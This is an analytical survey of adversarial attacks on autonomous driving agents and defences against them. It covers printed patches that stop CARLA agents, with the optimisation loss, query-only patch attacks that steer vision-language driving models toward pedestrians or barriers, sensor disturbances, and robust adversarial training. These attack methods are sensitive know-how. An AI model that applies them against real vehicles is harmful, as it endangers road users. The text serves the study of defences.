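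The opposite attack shifted a stopped car, which partly blocked the lane, out of the ego vehicle's path. In 4 of 10 cases, the ego vehicle braked late, which cut the time to collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. At 22 km/h, a car with 1.5 seconds left can still stop by braking at 2 m/s², so a delay of that size is not dangerous in itself. But in the worst case, only 0.1 seconds remained and a collision was unavoidable. Two illustrated cases ended in impacts at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

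### What 9 of 12 and 4 of 10 can establish

The car did not brake on the same 12 roads without the attack, so these tests are good evidence that the attack can cause needless braking, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would. If the roads were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 43 to 95 percent for needless braking (9 of 12) and from 12 to 74 percent for late braking (4 of 10). These intervals overlap so much that the tests can't establish whether needless braking is easier to cause than late braking.

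The true uncertainty is larger, because all the roads were in one simulated town and every test used the same driving software. Zhang and colleagues report that the car did not always brake on a second run of roads their attack program had identified as vulnerable. A repeat of the 12 tests might therefore give 7 or 11 successful attacks instead of 9. Some attacks failed because the tracker smoothed out the shift, or because the cruise control did not register the neighbouring car as close enough to brake for. Different tracker or cruise control settings could raise or lower the number of successes.

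The researchers also tested the needless-braking attack on larger sets of recordings, in which the traffic could not react. They counted a scene as dangerous if the predicted path of the shifted car came within 3 metres of the ego vehicle. This happened in 19 to 50 percent of scenes from a simulated dataset, depending on the detection model and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7 to 11 percent of scenes recorded by real vehicles. Spacing may explain part of the gap, since the closest predicted distance before the attack averaged about 7 metres in the real scenes and less than 5 metres in the simulated ones. Still, 9 of 12 is probably too high an estimate for ordinary traffic.

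Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence, PoseGuard, compares the data that different cars share about the area around each object that could affect the ego vehicle's path. It flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. On the recorded scenes, it detected between 49 and 84 percent of the attacks, with a threshold that also flagged 5 percent of harmless cases. The researchers do not specify what the car should do after an alarm. If it braked every time, the false alarms would cause more phantom braking. If it relied only on its own sensors, it would lose track of the hidden road users that data sharing is meant to reveal.

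## Printed patches that stop driving agents in the CARLA simulator

A car brakes for a projected pedestrian or a fake vehicle in a laser scan only if it mistakes it for a real object. An attacker who knows the inner workings of an end-to-end agent's network can instead search directly for a printed pattern that makes the network output a stop, whether or not the pattern resembles anything.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested adversarial patches on three agents in CARLA. Other researchers had submitted these agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. Many earlier studies had attacked a network on its own, but Wong and colleagues ran each agent unmodified, with all its controllers and rules. Their patches stopped all three agents. Patches meant to steer TCP and NEAT off course changed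 the networks' predictions but not the cars' paths.

### From waypoints to pedals

All three agents use cameras and no lidar. The Rails network outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly. The NEAT network outputs waypoints, and the TCP network has two branches, one for waypoints and one for commands.

*NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) places the car at (0, 0) with the y-axis pointing forward, so a waypoint at (0, 3) is 3 metres straight ahead. TCP predicts four waypoints, half a second apart. The distance between neighbouring waypoints sets the desired speed, and their direction sets the steering (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022, *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*). Waypoints 3 metres apart therefore mean a desired speed of 6 m/s.

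Two PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers turn these values into commands, one for the pedals and one for the steering. A PID controller corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Neither controller has any information about the road, so if the waypoints imply a speed of 0 m/s, the pedal controller brakes.

NEAT and TCP also have a GPS-based rule. The navigation system supplies a target point further along the route, and if the waypoints lead too far away from it, the agent ignores their direction and steers towards the target point. The rule does not affect speed.

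### A path of zero length

To design a patch, the researchers drove the agent past the chosen place several times and recorded its camera images. They then inserted a candidate patch into the images and let an optimisation program adjust its colours to minimise a quantity called the loss. For a stopping attack on waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), the main part of the loss is

A = Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

Each term in A is the squared distance between one waypoint and the car's present position. For a straight path with waypoints at 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres, A is 9 + 36 + 81 + 144 = 270. If the patch shrinks the path to a third of its length, A falls to 30 and the desired speed falls from 6 to 2 m/s. A reaches zero only when every waypoint lies at (0, 0). The planned path then keeps the car where it is for the next two seconds, so the controller brakes.

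Because Rails has no waypoints to shrink, the program optimizes the patch to make the agent brake fully. It minimizes the loss 1 − b, where b is the agent's brake command, between 0 and 1.

### Three agents on one stretch of road

Wong and colleagues placed the stopping patches on a straight road in Town 2, one of CARLA's artificial towns. All three agents completed the route without an infraction when there was no patch. Each agent stopped and failed to complete the route when shown a patch optimised for that agent. The run without a patch is an important control for NEAT because Wu and colleagues report that this agent got stuck about five times per kilometre on the Leaderboard's secret routes without any attacker.

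Two further control patches failed to stop the TCP agent. One was random noise, so an unfamiliar object on the road was not enough to stop the car. The other was optimised, but without accounting for how colours and lighting change in the simulator. Three repeats of the test gave the same results, which makes a lucky run unlikely. They are weak evidence about the success rate, however, because an attack that works only 37 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

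The Leaderboard counts a car that never finishes as a failure whether it braked gently or hard, so the failures don't measure how dangerous the braking would be for a car behind.

### Wrong directions that never reached the wheels

The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and to make it drive straight on at a right-hand bend. At first every patch failed, although the networks' predicted directions had changed as intended. On the straight road, for example, TCP's waypoints pointed left but the steering command did not.

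To find out why, the researchers replaced the network's predicted direction with a constant wrong one in some runs and switched off the agents' rules in others.

| Source of the wrong direction | Rules | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | On | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| Constant value set by hand | On | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| Patch | Off | Left the lane | Stayed in lane |
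| Constant value set by hand | Off | Left the lane | Left the lane |

With TCP, the patch was clearly strong enough to move the car out of its lane, and only the rules prevented this. NEAT's result is harder to explain, because the patch failed even with the rules off. Wong and colleagues suspect that the PID controller blocked the patch's effect. But the same controller did not block the constant wrong direction, so perhaps the patch's effect was too weak or too brief. At the bend, the patch had only made NEAT's network predict a gentler right turn.

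The researchers also analysed the Leaderboard's routes and found that the GPS-based rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30 percent or more of the locations in Town 2. The rules alone would not prevent an attack at the remaining locations (up to 70 percent), but an attack would not necessarily work there.

### Why nothing overruled the stop

The navigation route gives an agent a second source of information about direction. If the target point is straight ahead on a straight road, a sharp left turn is almost certainly wrong, and a simple rule can detect it without the camera. The route does not provide a similar check on speed. A red light, a pedestrian or a queue can require the agent to stop almost anywhere, and a camera-only agent can detect them only in the same images that contain the patch.

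The Leaderboard version of TCP also combines its two branches' braking signals cautiously, by applying the larger value. If one branch outputs 0.8 and the other 0, the car brakes at 0.8 rather than at the average of 0.4. This helps the car brake when one branch misses a hazard, but it also means that a patch can trigger braking by fooling only one branch.

A successful stop probably also sustains itself, because once the car is standing still, the patch stays in view at the same size and angle, and the next image produces the same prediction. A steering attack has to keep working while the car moves and its view changes, which may partly explain why the steering attacks used a larger patch area than the stopping attacks.

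A creep rule like TransFuser's could end an unwarranted stop, but only after a long wait. Wu and colleagues note that such rules are common in agents with lidar. Lidar would not detect a flat patch as an obstacle, so the car would probably start moving again. A camera-only agent would need other evidence that the road is clear before it could safely override its network's stop command.

Rails would have been a good test of this explanation because it receives no target points. The steering experiments covered only TCP and NEAT.

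### The cost of the steering rule

A rule that overrides the network's steering also hides how well the network steers. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rule in the default controller of Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark. The controller steers towards the target point whenever that requires a smaller angle than the model's own plan, or when the tracking error is large. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of the frames.

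They switched the rule off on ten routes and compared driving scores, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The score of one agent, UniAD, fell from 53 to 20, while that of another, VAD, stayed at 52. A dummy agent scored 49, although it ignored its sensors and steered towards the target point at a constant 5 m/s. Much of UniAD's original score evidently came from the controller.

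The rule can also suppress a necessary swerve, because steering around an obstacle usually takes a sharper angle than steering towards the target point. The rule does not use the camera, so it treats an evasive change of direction the same way as a malicious one.

Only two of the eight models in that study use this controller, so many newer agents may lack the protection it gave TCP. Their networks may still depend on target points. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents learn to steer straight towards the next target point as a shortcut, which helps them recover from mistakes but can cause severe steering errors when the point is far away.

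### Known weights, few places and unlit patches

Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the weights of the agent's network, the numbers it learned in training. This assumption is realistic for open-source agents but less so for a carmaker's software. They tested attacks at two locations in one town, but the stopping attacks at only one. The agents date from 2021 and 2022. Unlike some later Leaderboard entries, none of them combines cameras with lidar.

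Daylight in CARLA bleached the patches' colours and made optimisation difficult, so the researchers also set the patches to display their colours regardless of the simulator's lighting. This may matter a great deal, since the optimised patch had failed against TCP without colour correction. A print on a real road would have to work in sun, shade and rain. A later section considers whether any patch affects a real car this way.

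Two other studies suggest that an attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the model's weights. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) uses a distorted picture on the road that looks like a car from the approaching camera's position. Shuvo and Hossain tuned the pictures on one object detector, YOLOv2, and tested them in CARLA on four detectors that they had not attacked directly. The table gives their success scores over distances of 3 to 9 metres. A score of 1 would mean that the picture fooled the detector throughout.

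| Detector | Success measure | Distance at which the effect peaked (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 8 |
| SSD | 0.54 | 7 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.52 | 7 |
| RetinaNet | 0.27 | 6 |

The attack carried over to other detectors because the picture has the wheels and edges of a real car, which every car detector has to recognise. This makes it more like the projected pedestrian than like an abstract patch fitted to one network. RetinaNet resisted it best, but Shuvo and Hossain attribute that to its generally weaker detection, so it would presumably miss more real cars too. They measured detector errors, not driving, and the hard braking in their later traffic simulation is an assumption.

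Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three newer systems, vision-language models that recommend driving actions in words. They could query the models but had no access to the weights. Patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard produced the attacker's chosen recommendation in 74 to 76 percent of frames. Without a patch, the models gave inappropriate recommendations in only 4 to 6 percent of frames. The chosen actions were to accelerate towards a pedestrian and to turn into a motorway barrier, so the study does not cover needless stops. It also scored the recommendation and not the car's path, and the two can differ, as when TCP's network predicted a turn out of the lane but the car stayed in it.

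### Blur, ghost objects and interference

An attacker may also disrupt the camera without aiming for a particular manoeuvre. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested three disturbances of this kind on TransFuser and on InterFuser, another agent that combines cameras with lidar:

- **Blur**, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser.
- **Ghost objects**, small changes to the pixels that make object detectors report things that are not there.
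- **Electromagnetic interference**, which puts coloured strips across the picture.

The researchers applied all three disturbances to the simulated camera images and left the lidar intact. They had no access to the agents' networks. Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, with the disturbance in every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about two a second at 20 frames a second). The table shows driving scores out of 100 for the stronger ghost-object setting and the highest severity of interference.

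| Disturbance | Frames affected | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | 1 in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | All | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ghost objects | 1 in 4 | 21.6 | 35 |
| Ghost objects | 1 in 11 | 60 | 42 |
| Interference | All | 0.26 | 60 |
| Interference | 1 in 4 | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference | 1 in 11 | 21.6 | 100 |

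The results for blur are the most convincing, because both agents did worse the more often it occurred. The results for interference show no such pattern. InterFuser scored a perfect 100 in three of its 18 disturbed runs, better than it did without disturbance. The study gives only one score per setting, and small differences in timing can change which cars an agent meets, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

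Only a few runs resembled the stops that the patches caused. Under constant severe interference, TransFuser got stuck 3 metres into the route without a recorded collision. Sahu and colleagues write that in such cases the agent left its lane and an obstacle eventually blocked it, so it may not have frozen. Under constant medium interference, TransFuser ran out of time after 70 percent of the route, again without a collision.

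Collisions were much more common, occurring in 14 of TransFuser's 18 disturbed runs. Even the ghost objects, which might be expected to cause phantom braking, led mainly to collisions, possibly because the attack makes ordinary object detectors report false objects, while TransFuser plans from a learned mixture of camera and lidar features. But the counts don't separate cars the agent hit from cars that hit it, so some collisions may have followed needless braking.

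InterFuser held up better overall. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which applies safety constraints before the agent's plan reaches the pedals. This is plausible, although they did not test the agent with the controller switched off. The same caution was a drawback in the run without any disturbance, where InterFuser drove slowly, made "non-essential pre-emptive stops" and ran out of time with a quarter of the route left.

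### A detector without false alarms

The second part of the study is a detector for the three disturbances, also named AD². It is a small neural network that compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, and each moment with the one before. Disturbances often cause mismatches between the cameras or between moments. The researchers trained the detector on one route and tested it on another. For comparison, they also tested CyberDet, an earlier and larger detector.

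| Result on the test route (%) | AD² | CyberDet |
|---|---|---|
| Blur correctly identified | 100 | 100 |
| Ghost objects correctly identified | 100 | 99.3 |
| Interference correctly identified | 100 | 95.7 |
| Clean samples wrongly flagged | 0 | 2.5 |

CyberDet's overall accuracy is 98.1 percent, but a car that checks 20 frames a second and wrongly flags 2.5 percent of them would average one false alarm every two seconds. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples. At 95 percent confidence, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 600, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at that frame rate.

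How the car responds to an alarm therefore matters as much as the detection rate. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could stop safely, but then every false alarm would cause phantom braking, as with PoseGuard. They leave such responses to future work and did not test whether the detector improves an agent's driving.

The perfect score also applies only to the three disturbances in the detector's training data, and to attackers who know nothing about the detector. The tests did not include printed patches, which a check for inconsistent images may miss. A patch is a real object in the scene, so it appears in the right place in every camera and moves between frames as a road marking would.

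## Reinforcement-learning drivers trained against an adversary

Robust training searches for an agent's weaknesses while the agent is still learning and can adapt to them, whereas an attacker who designs a printed patch searches for weaknesses in a finished agent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while a second learned policy, the adversary, disturbed them with extra forces. Later researchers applied the idea to driving. Typically, the adversary learns against a fixed driver, then the driver learns against the fixed adversary, and these two steps repeat for many rounds.

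### The max-min formula

In its basic form the game is

max_π min_ν E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the driver's policy and ν is the adversary's. At time step t, sₜ is the true traffic situation, aₜ is the action the car carries out, and r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Σₜ adds up the rewards over a drive, and E averages over everything random in traffic. For any given driver, the adversary chooses ν to make this average as low as possible. The driver is trained to make that lowest average as high as possible.

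An adversary without limits could make any driver crash, and the driver would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore cap the size of each perturbation, ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε, as in the first section. Some also cap the number of interventions:

Σₜ xₜ ≤ N

where xₜ is 1 if the adversary intervenes at step t and 0 if it does not, and N is the number of interventions allowed per drive.

The adversary can perturb what the driver observes, oₜ, or what the car does:

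- **Perturbed observation:** aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ)
- **Perturbed action:** aₜ = π(oₜ) + δₜ

When the adversary perturbs the action, the limit on δₜ also limits the immediate harm. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines the executed action as (1 − α) times the driver's action plus α times the adversary's. With α = 0.2, if the driver brakes at 6 m/s² and the adversary accelerates at 6 m/s², the car still brakes at 3.6 m/s². The driver also observes the result correctly and can compensate at the next step.

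The effect of a perturbed observation has no such built-in limit. A tiny δₜ may turn hard braking into hard acceleration if the policy is sensitive enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that adding attacks to the training data, a standard defence for image classifiers, was ineffective for many reinforcement-learning tasks. They added a term to the training objective that keeps the policy's actions similar when its observations change slightly.

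*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes both from worst-case changes in the environment itself, such as a slippery road. An adversary that controls the car ahead also changes the environment, and the next section covers that case.

### A driver that is slower for nothing

Suppose a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its reward is its average speed in m/s, minus 10 if it crashes. Training can produce either of two drivers (the numbers are invented):

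| | Fast driver | Cautious driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 13 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Crash probability in normal traffic | 0 | 0 |
| Crash probability under attack | 50% | 5% |
| Expected reward in normal traffic | 13 | 11 |
| Expected reward under attack | 8 | 10.5 |

The max-min formula compares only the last row, so it selects the cautious driver. In normal traffic, that driver is 2 m/s slower and no safer.

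If attacks occur on a fraction q of drives, the fast driver scores 13 − 5q on average and the cautious one 11 − 0.5q. The cautious driver does better only if q is above 44 percent. With a crash penalty of 1,000 instead of 10, which is closer to how bad people consider a crash, that threshold falls to about 0.4 percent. But the max-min formula doesn't include q, so it selects the same driver whether attacks are common or never happen. The braking rule in the first section, by contrast, depended on the probability that the obstacle was real.

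The same reasoning applies to a single sensor reading. An oncoming car travelling at 15 m/s appears to be 60 metres away, so it will arrive in 4 seconds, which leaves enough time for a 3.5-second turn. If the car might be 10 metres closer than it appears, it could arrive in 3.3 seconds, and the driver should wait. When attacks are constant in training, every reading is wrong in whichever direction does the most harm. The driver can learn to treat every adequate gap as too small, and in normal traffic it then brakes when it could have turned. If attacks are rare in training, most readings are accurate, and the driver can learn that gaps are usually as large as they appear.

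### Two studies of one left turn

A group based mainly at Beijing Jiaotong University tested two robust training methods on such a left turn in SUMO, a traffic simulator without camera images. The driver receives its own speed and heading, along with the positions and velocities of up to six nearby vehicles. It controls only acceleration and braking, each up to 7.6 m/s². The adversary picks a target acceleration, then computes a small change to the observations that pushes the policy towards that target.

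*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presented IGCARL, which adds two constraints to training. The first requires the driver's actions under accurate observations to have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's network. The second limits how much an attack may change the driver's action. In the paper's illustration, an attack makes a driver trained without the second constraint switch from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 6 m/s². A driver trained with that constraint still brakes under attack, at 6 m/s² instead of 5.

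*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, a training method that lets the adversary attack at most five steps in a drive of up to 30. The adversary therefore has to learn when an attack does the most damage. Because this gives the driver few attacked examples to learn from, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also limits how far an attack may change the driver's behaviour.

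The table compares the methods with four baselines. PPO is ordinary reinforcement learning, SAC-Lag and FNI add safety constraints, and DARRL trains under continuous attacks. Collision rates are percentages of drives, attacks have strength ε = 0.05, and speeds are averages without attack.

| Driver | 2025: no attack | 2025: attack | 2025: speed (m/s) | 2026: no attack | 2026: attack | 2026: speed (m/s) |
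|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 99.0 | 13.05 | 0 | 87.3 | 12.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 0 | 92.3 | 13.12 | 3.7 | 50.5 | 12.68 |
| FNI | 0 | 93.0 | 12.76 | 0 | 76.7 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 31.8 | 12.78 | 18.3 | 57.8 | 12.73 |
| IGCARL | 0 | 12.8 | 12.57 | – | – | – |
| CARRL | – | – | – | 0 | 4.4 | 10.98 |

Both methods prevented most of the crashes. Without attack, IGCARL was 4 percent slower than PPO, and CARRL was 15 percent slower. PPO never crashed in normal traffic either, so CARRL's lower speed did not make it safer there, much as in the invented example. Wei and colleagues consider the loss of speed justified in a safety-critical task. Even CARRL crashed in 38.7 percent of drives when the attack strength rose to 0.07.

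The results in the table don't establish which method is better. Without an attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5 percent of drives in one study and 18.3 percent in the other, so the training or the test conditions must have differed.

The results also depend on how good the adversary is. IGCARL crashed in 25.5 percent of drives at strength 0.03 but only 12.8 percent at 0.05. An ideal adversary would cause at least as many crashes at the higher strength, because it could still use the smaller perturbations. Unless the researchers trained a separate driver for each strength, the adversary at 0.05 evidently missed attacks that would have worked. The measured collision rates are therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

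### Caution, aggression and unfinished turns

Wei and colleagues trained a variant of CARRL under attacks at every step. Both this variant and DARRL drove in an "overly aggressive" way, even without an attack, although they argue that defending every moment equally enforces "unnecessary caution". They attribute the aggression to a lack of undisturbed examples, which kept the drivers from learning a stable pattern of normal driving. Another possible reason is that when a driver crashes under attack whatever it does, speed is the only part of the reward it can still improve. Constant attacks can make a driver too cautious or too aggressive, and in this study the slow driver was the one trained on rare attacks.

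CARRL may also have been too hesitant when the attacks never stopped. In that test, its collision rate was 26.8 percent lower than the constantly attacked variant's, but its success rate was also 6.5 percent lower. If these are percentage points, as similar figures in the study are, the share of drives that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn was 33 points higher for CARRL. A driver that waits at the junction until time runs out would produce this result.

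The 2025 results include a clearer case. At attack strength 0.03, a driver trained with the standard algorithm TD3 completed 3 percent of its turns, crashed in 45 percent, and did neither in the remaining 52 percent. Its average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 m/s. The other drivers mostly kept or increased their speed under attack and crashed, which suggests they failed to brake when they needed to. Neither study counted needless braking directly, so a driver that braked sharply for nothing and then completed the turn would count as a success.

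The adversary's reward matters here too. In both studies, the driver earns its speed divided by 15 m/s at each step and loses 1 point for a collision. In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the driver loses. Stopping a car that would otherwise travel at 13 m/s reduces the driver's reward by 0.87 points per step, so two steps at a standstill lose it more than the collision penalty. (A crash that ends the drive loses it more, because it also ends all later reward.) A zero-sum adversary may therefore learn to cause phantom braking. Fan and colleagues regard such attacks as a distraction from serious failures, and both studies reward the adversary only for collisions. That makes sense for preventing crashes, but it gives the driver little practice against attacks that only make it stop.

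*Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary may learn faster than the driver, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

### Steering attacks on a modular and an end-to-end agent

In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues perturbed a driving agent's actions on a simulated freeway in CARLA, whereas the SUMO attacks changed observations. The agent's car travelled at 16 m/s and had to overtake six cars travelling at 6 m/s. A learned adversary added errors to the steering that were timed to cause a side collision, but it could not affect the throttle or brakes.

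One agent was CARLA's built-in autopilot, a modular stack that plans a path from a map and follows it with PID controllers. The other was an end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning on camera images with each pixel labeled by object type. Most attacks succeeded once the average error, on a scale where 1 is the mechanical limit of the steering, passed about 0.6 for the modular agent and 0.5 for the end-to-end agent. The average time from the start of a successful attack to the crash was 1.14 seconds for the modular agent and 0.87 seconds for the end-to-end agent. Both times are shorter than 1.25 seconds, the fastest human reaction time the researchers cite for complex road conditions.

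They credit the modular agent's controller, which measures the deviation from the planned path and corrects it immediately. The end-to-end agent was also rewarded for speed and other goals, so it had learned to give up some steering precision for them. Wong and colleagues likewise found that controllers and rules could override a misled network's steering. But in Wong's tests the error was in the network's output, before the controller, whereas here it came after the controller, which could only correct the resulting drift.

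The modular agent's advantage is modest and may not come only from its modular design. The researchers ran only ten simulations per attack strength. The modular agent also had a map, while the other relied on images. It was largely handwritten too, so the experiment compares conventional control with learning as much as it compares modular with end-to-end design.

The researchers then trained the end-to-end agent further under attack. This improved its driving under attack but worsened its normal driving, because the agent had overfitted to the attacks. Adjusting the mix of attacked and normal drives helped only partly. A network with separate parts for normal driving and for attacks avoided the decline in normal driving, but it required advance knowledge of the attacker's strategy.

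### Three million kilometres among copies

Self-play also trains a driver among other learned policies, but these try to reach their own destinations rather than make it fail. Copies of one policy control all the vehicles, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km, with up to 150 road users at a time, and used no human driving data. The simulator gave each copy of the policy different reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each copy had access only to its own weights, so it had to cope with neighbours whose driving styles were unknown to it.

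After training, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or leaving the road), equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving at about 20 km/h. This result applies to traffic in which copies of the same policy drove every vehicle, all set to prioritise safety. For this test, the researchers also reduced the random errors in vehicle motion and let the policy act more often.

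The policy also did well in traffic. In 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo recordings, with rule-based traffic, it had 187 collisions. The researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene covered less than 100 metres, so the policy drove at most 4,400 km in total, or at most 880 km per avoidable, at-fault collision. Ordinary driving should be easier, because these scenes include merges and unprotected turns, but 880 km is still far less than 3 million km.

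### Overfitting to familiar drivers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play policies on 1,000 difficult scenes from the same Waymo dataset. A policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among rule-based cars that only follow their lane and keep a distance. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. The policy's overall score was 59 out of 100 among copies, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among replayed human drivers, who could not react to it.

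The two studies are compatible because they tested different policies in different traffic. The 3 million km figure is for GIGAFLOW's policy driving among copies of itself, and Distelzweig and colleagues also found very few collisions when their policies drove among their own copies. Each of their policies learned from a single fixed reward, so every other driver in training had the same style. They credit GIGAFLOW's varied rewards with narrowing the gap, which fits GIGAFLOW's good results among rule-based cars.

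Varied rewards may not be enough without GIGAFLOW's scale. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) also varied the rewards, but its better policy trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500, and used a network a tenth the size. It did much worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA's routes. In 17 percent of the scenarios, the car got stuck. Sometimes it pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming car, both braked, and neither moved again. Other times it stopped in the middle of a tight turn although there was room to finish.

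The standoffs arise because the policy relies on the other driver to cooperate. In 63 further tests, two copies of the policy approached the same junction or roundabout, one on the main road and one on a side road. They never collided, but in 59 percent of the tests the car on the main road gave way. This works between copies because the car on the side road takes the gap. A human on the side road would normally wait, so both cars might stop, and a driver behind the main-road car would think it had braked for no reason.

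A little human data can correct such habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a small policy to imitate human drivers, then penalised the self-play policy for straying far from it. With three hours of recordings, at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1 to 0.6 percent of scenes. The policy also left larger gaps and waited for others, taking 64 steps per scene on average instead of 38. The replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond to its braking.

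## Learned drivers behind a car that brakes for no reason

A car that brakes for a shadow creates a real hazard for the learned agent driving behind it. The agent has to avoid a crash without braking so hard that it creates a greater hazard for the next driver back.

### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

A small slowdown by a leading vehicle can grow as it travels back through the traffic, as *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) notes. A line of cars is string stable if a change of speed does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. Suppose every car's largest loss of speed is g times that of the car ahead. If the first car loses Δv₀, the nth car behind it loses

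Δvₙ = gⁿ × Δv₀

The factor g is the gain, and the line is string stable if g is at most 1. Strictly, g must be at most 1 for both slow and quick changes of speed.

In the following example, all cars travel at 30 m/s. The first car brakes for no reason, slows by 5 m/s (11 mph, near the low end of the speed drops in typical Tesla complaints), and then speeds back up.

| Car | Speed lost, gain 1.2 (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Speed lost, gain 0.8 (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) |
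|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 5.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 1st follower | 6.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| 2nd follower | 7.2 | 22.8 | 3.2 | 26.8 |
| 3rd follower | 8.6 | 21.4 | 2.6 | 27.4 |
| 4th follower | 10.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 28.0 |
| 5th follower | 12.4 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 28.4 |

The tenth follower would stop completely with a gain of 1.2 but barely slow down with a gain of 0.8. Real gains vary with the size and abruptness of the slowdown, so a constant gain is a simplification.

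A late reaction alone can produce a gain of 1.2. Suppose a driver who likes to stay 1 second behind the car ahead copies its 5 m/s slowdown 1.5 seconds late. By the following-gap calculation in the first section, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres. A 1-second gap is only 5 metres shorter at the lower speed, so the driver is now 2.5 metres too close. Driving 1 m/s slower than the car ahead for 2.5 seconds restores the gap, but the driver has then slowed by 6 m/s in total, 1.2 times as much as the car ahead.

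A gain below 1 is possible only if the follower has spare room and the slowdown is temporary. If the first car stayed at 25 m/s, every car behind it would eventually have to slow to that speed too. Phantom braking is usually brief, so a follower with a generous gap can absorb part of it.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes this effect with real cars. Researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track, with about 12 metres of road per car. Stop-and-go waves developed although nothing blocked the track, and a single automated car then damped them. University employees drove the other cars.

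A follower can have a gain above 1 and still avoid every crash itself, but a car several places back may then crash. Most of the tests below use only two cars, so they can't establish string stability.

### A lead car trained to cause crashes

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) let a learned adversary drive the lead car. The adversary chose the car's acceleration 25 times a second and earned more reward for a smaller time gap between it and the car behind. It did not tamper with the follower's sensors.

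The researchers tested two learned agents following a lead car on a simulated straight motorway. One had learned by imitation and the other by RL, and both aimed to stay 2 seconds behind. Each drive ended after five minutes or at a collision. The table gives the average number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 drives, for four limits on the lead car's speed.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation follower | RL follower |
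|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Across all runs, the imitation follower crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 drives (22 percent) and the RL follower crashed 16 times in 50,000 (0.03 percent). These totals include the early drives, when the adversary was still learning.

In an earlier 10-hour test with scripted lead cars, some of which made emergency manoeuvres, neither follower crashed. The imitation follower looked safer, since its time gap never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the RL follower's fell to 1.11. Ordinary testing therefore ranked the two followers in the wrong order, at least for resistance to a hostile lead car.

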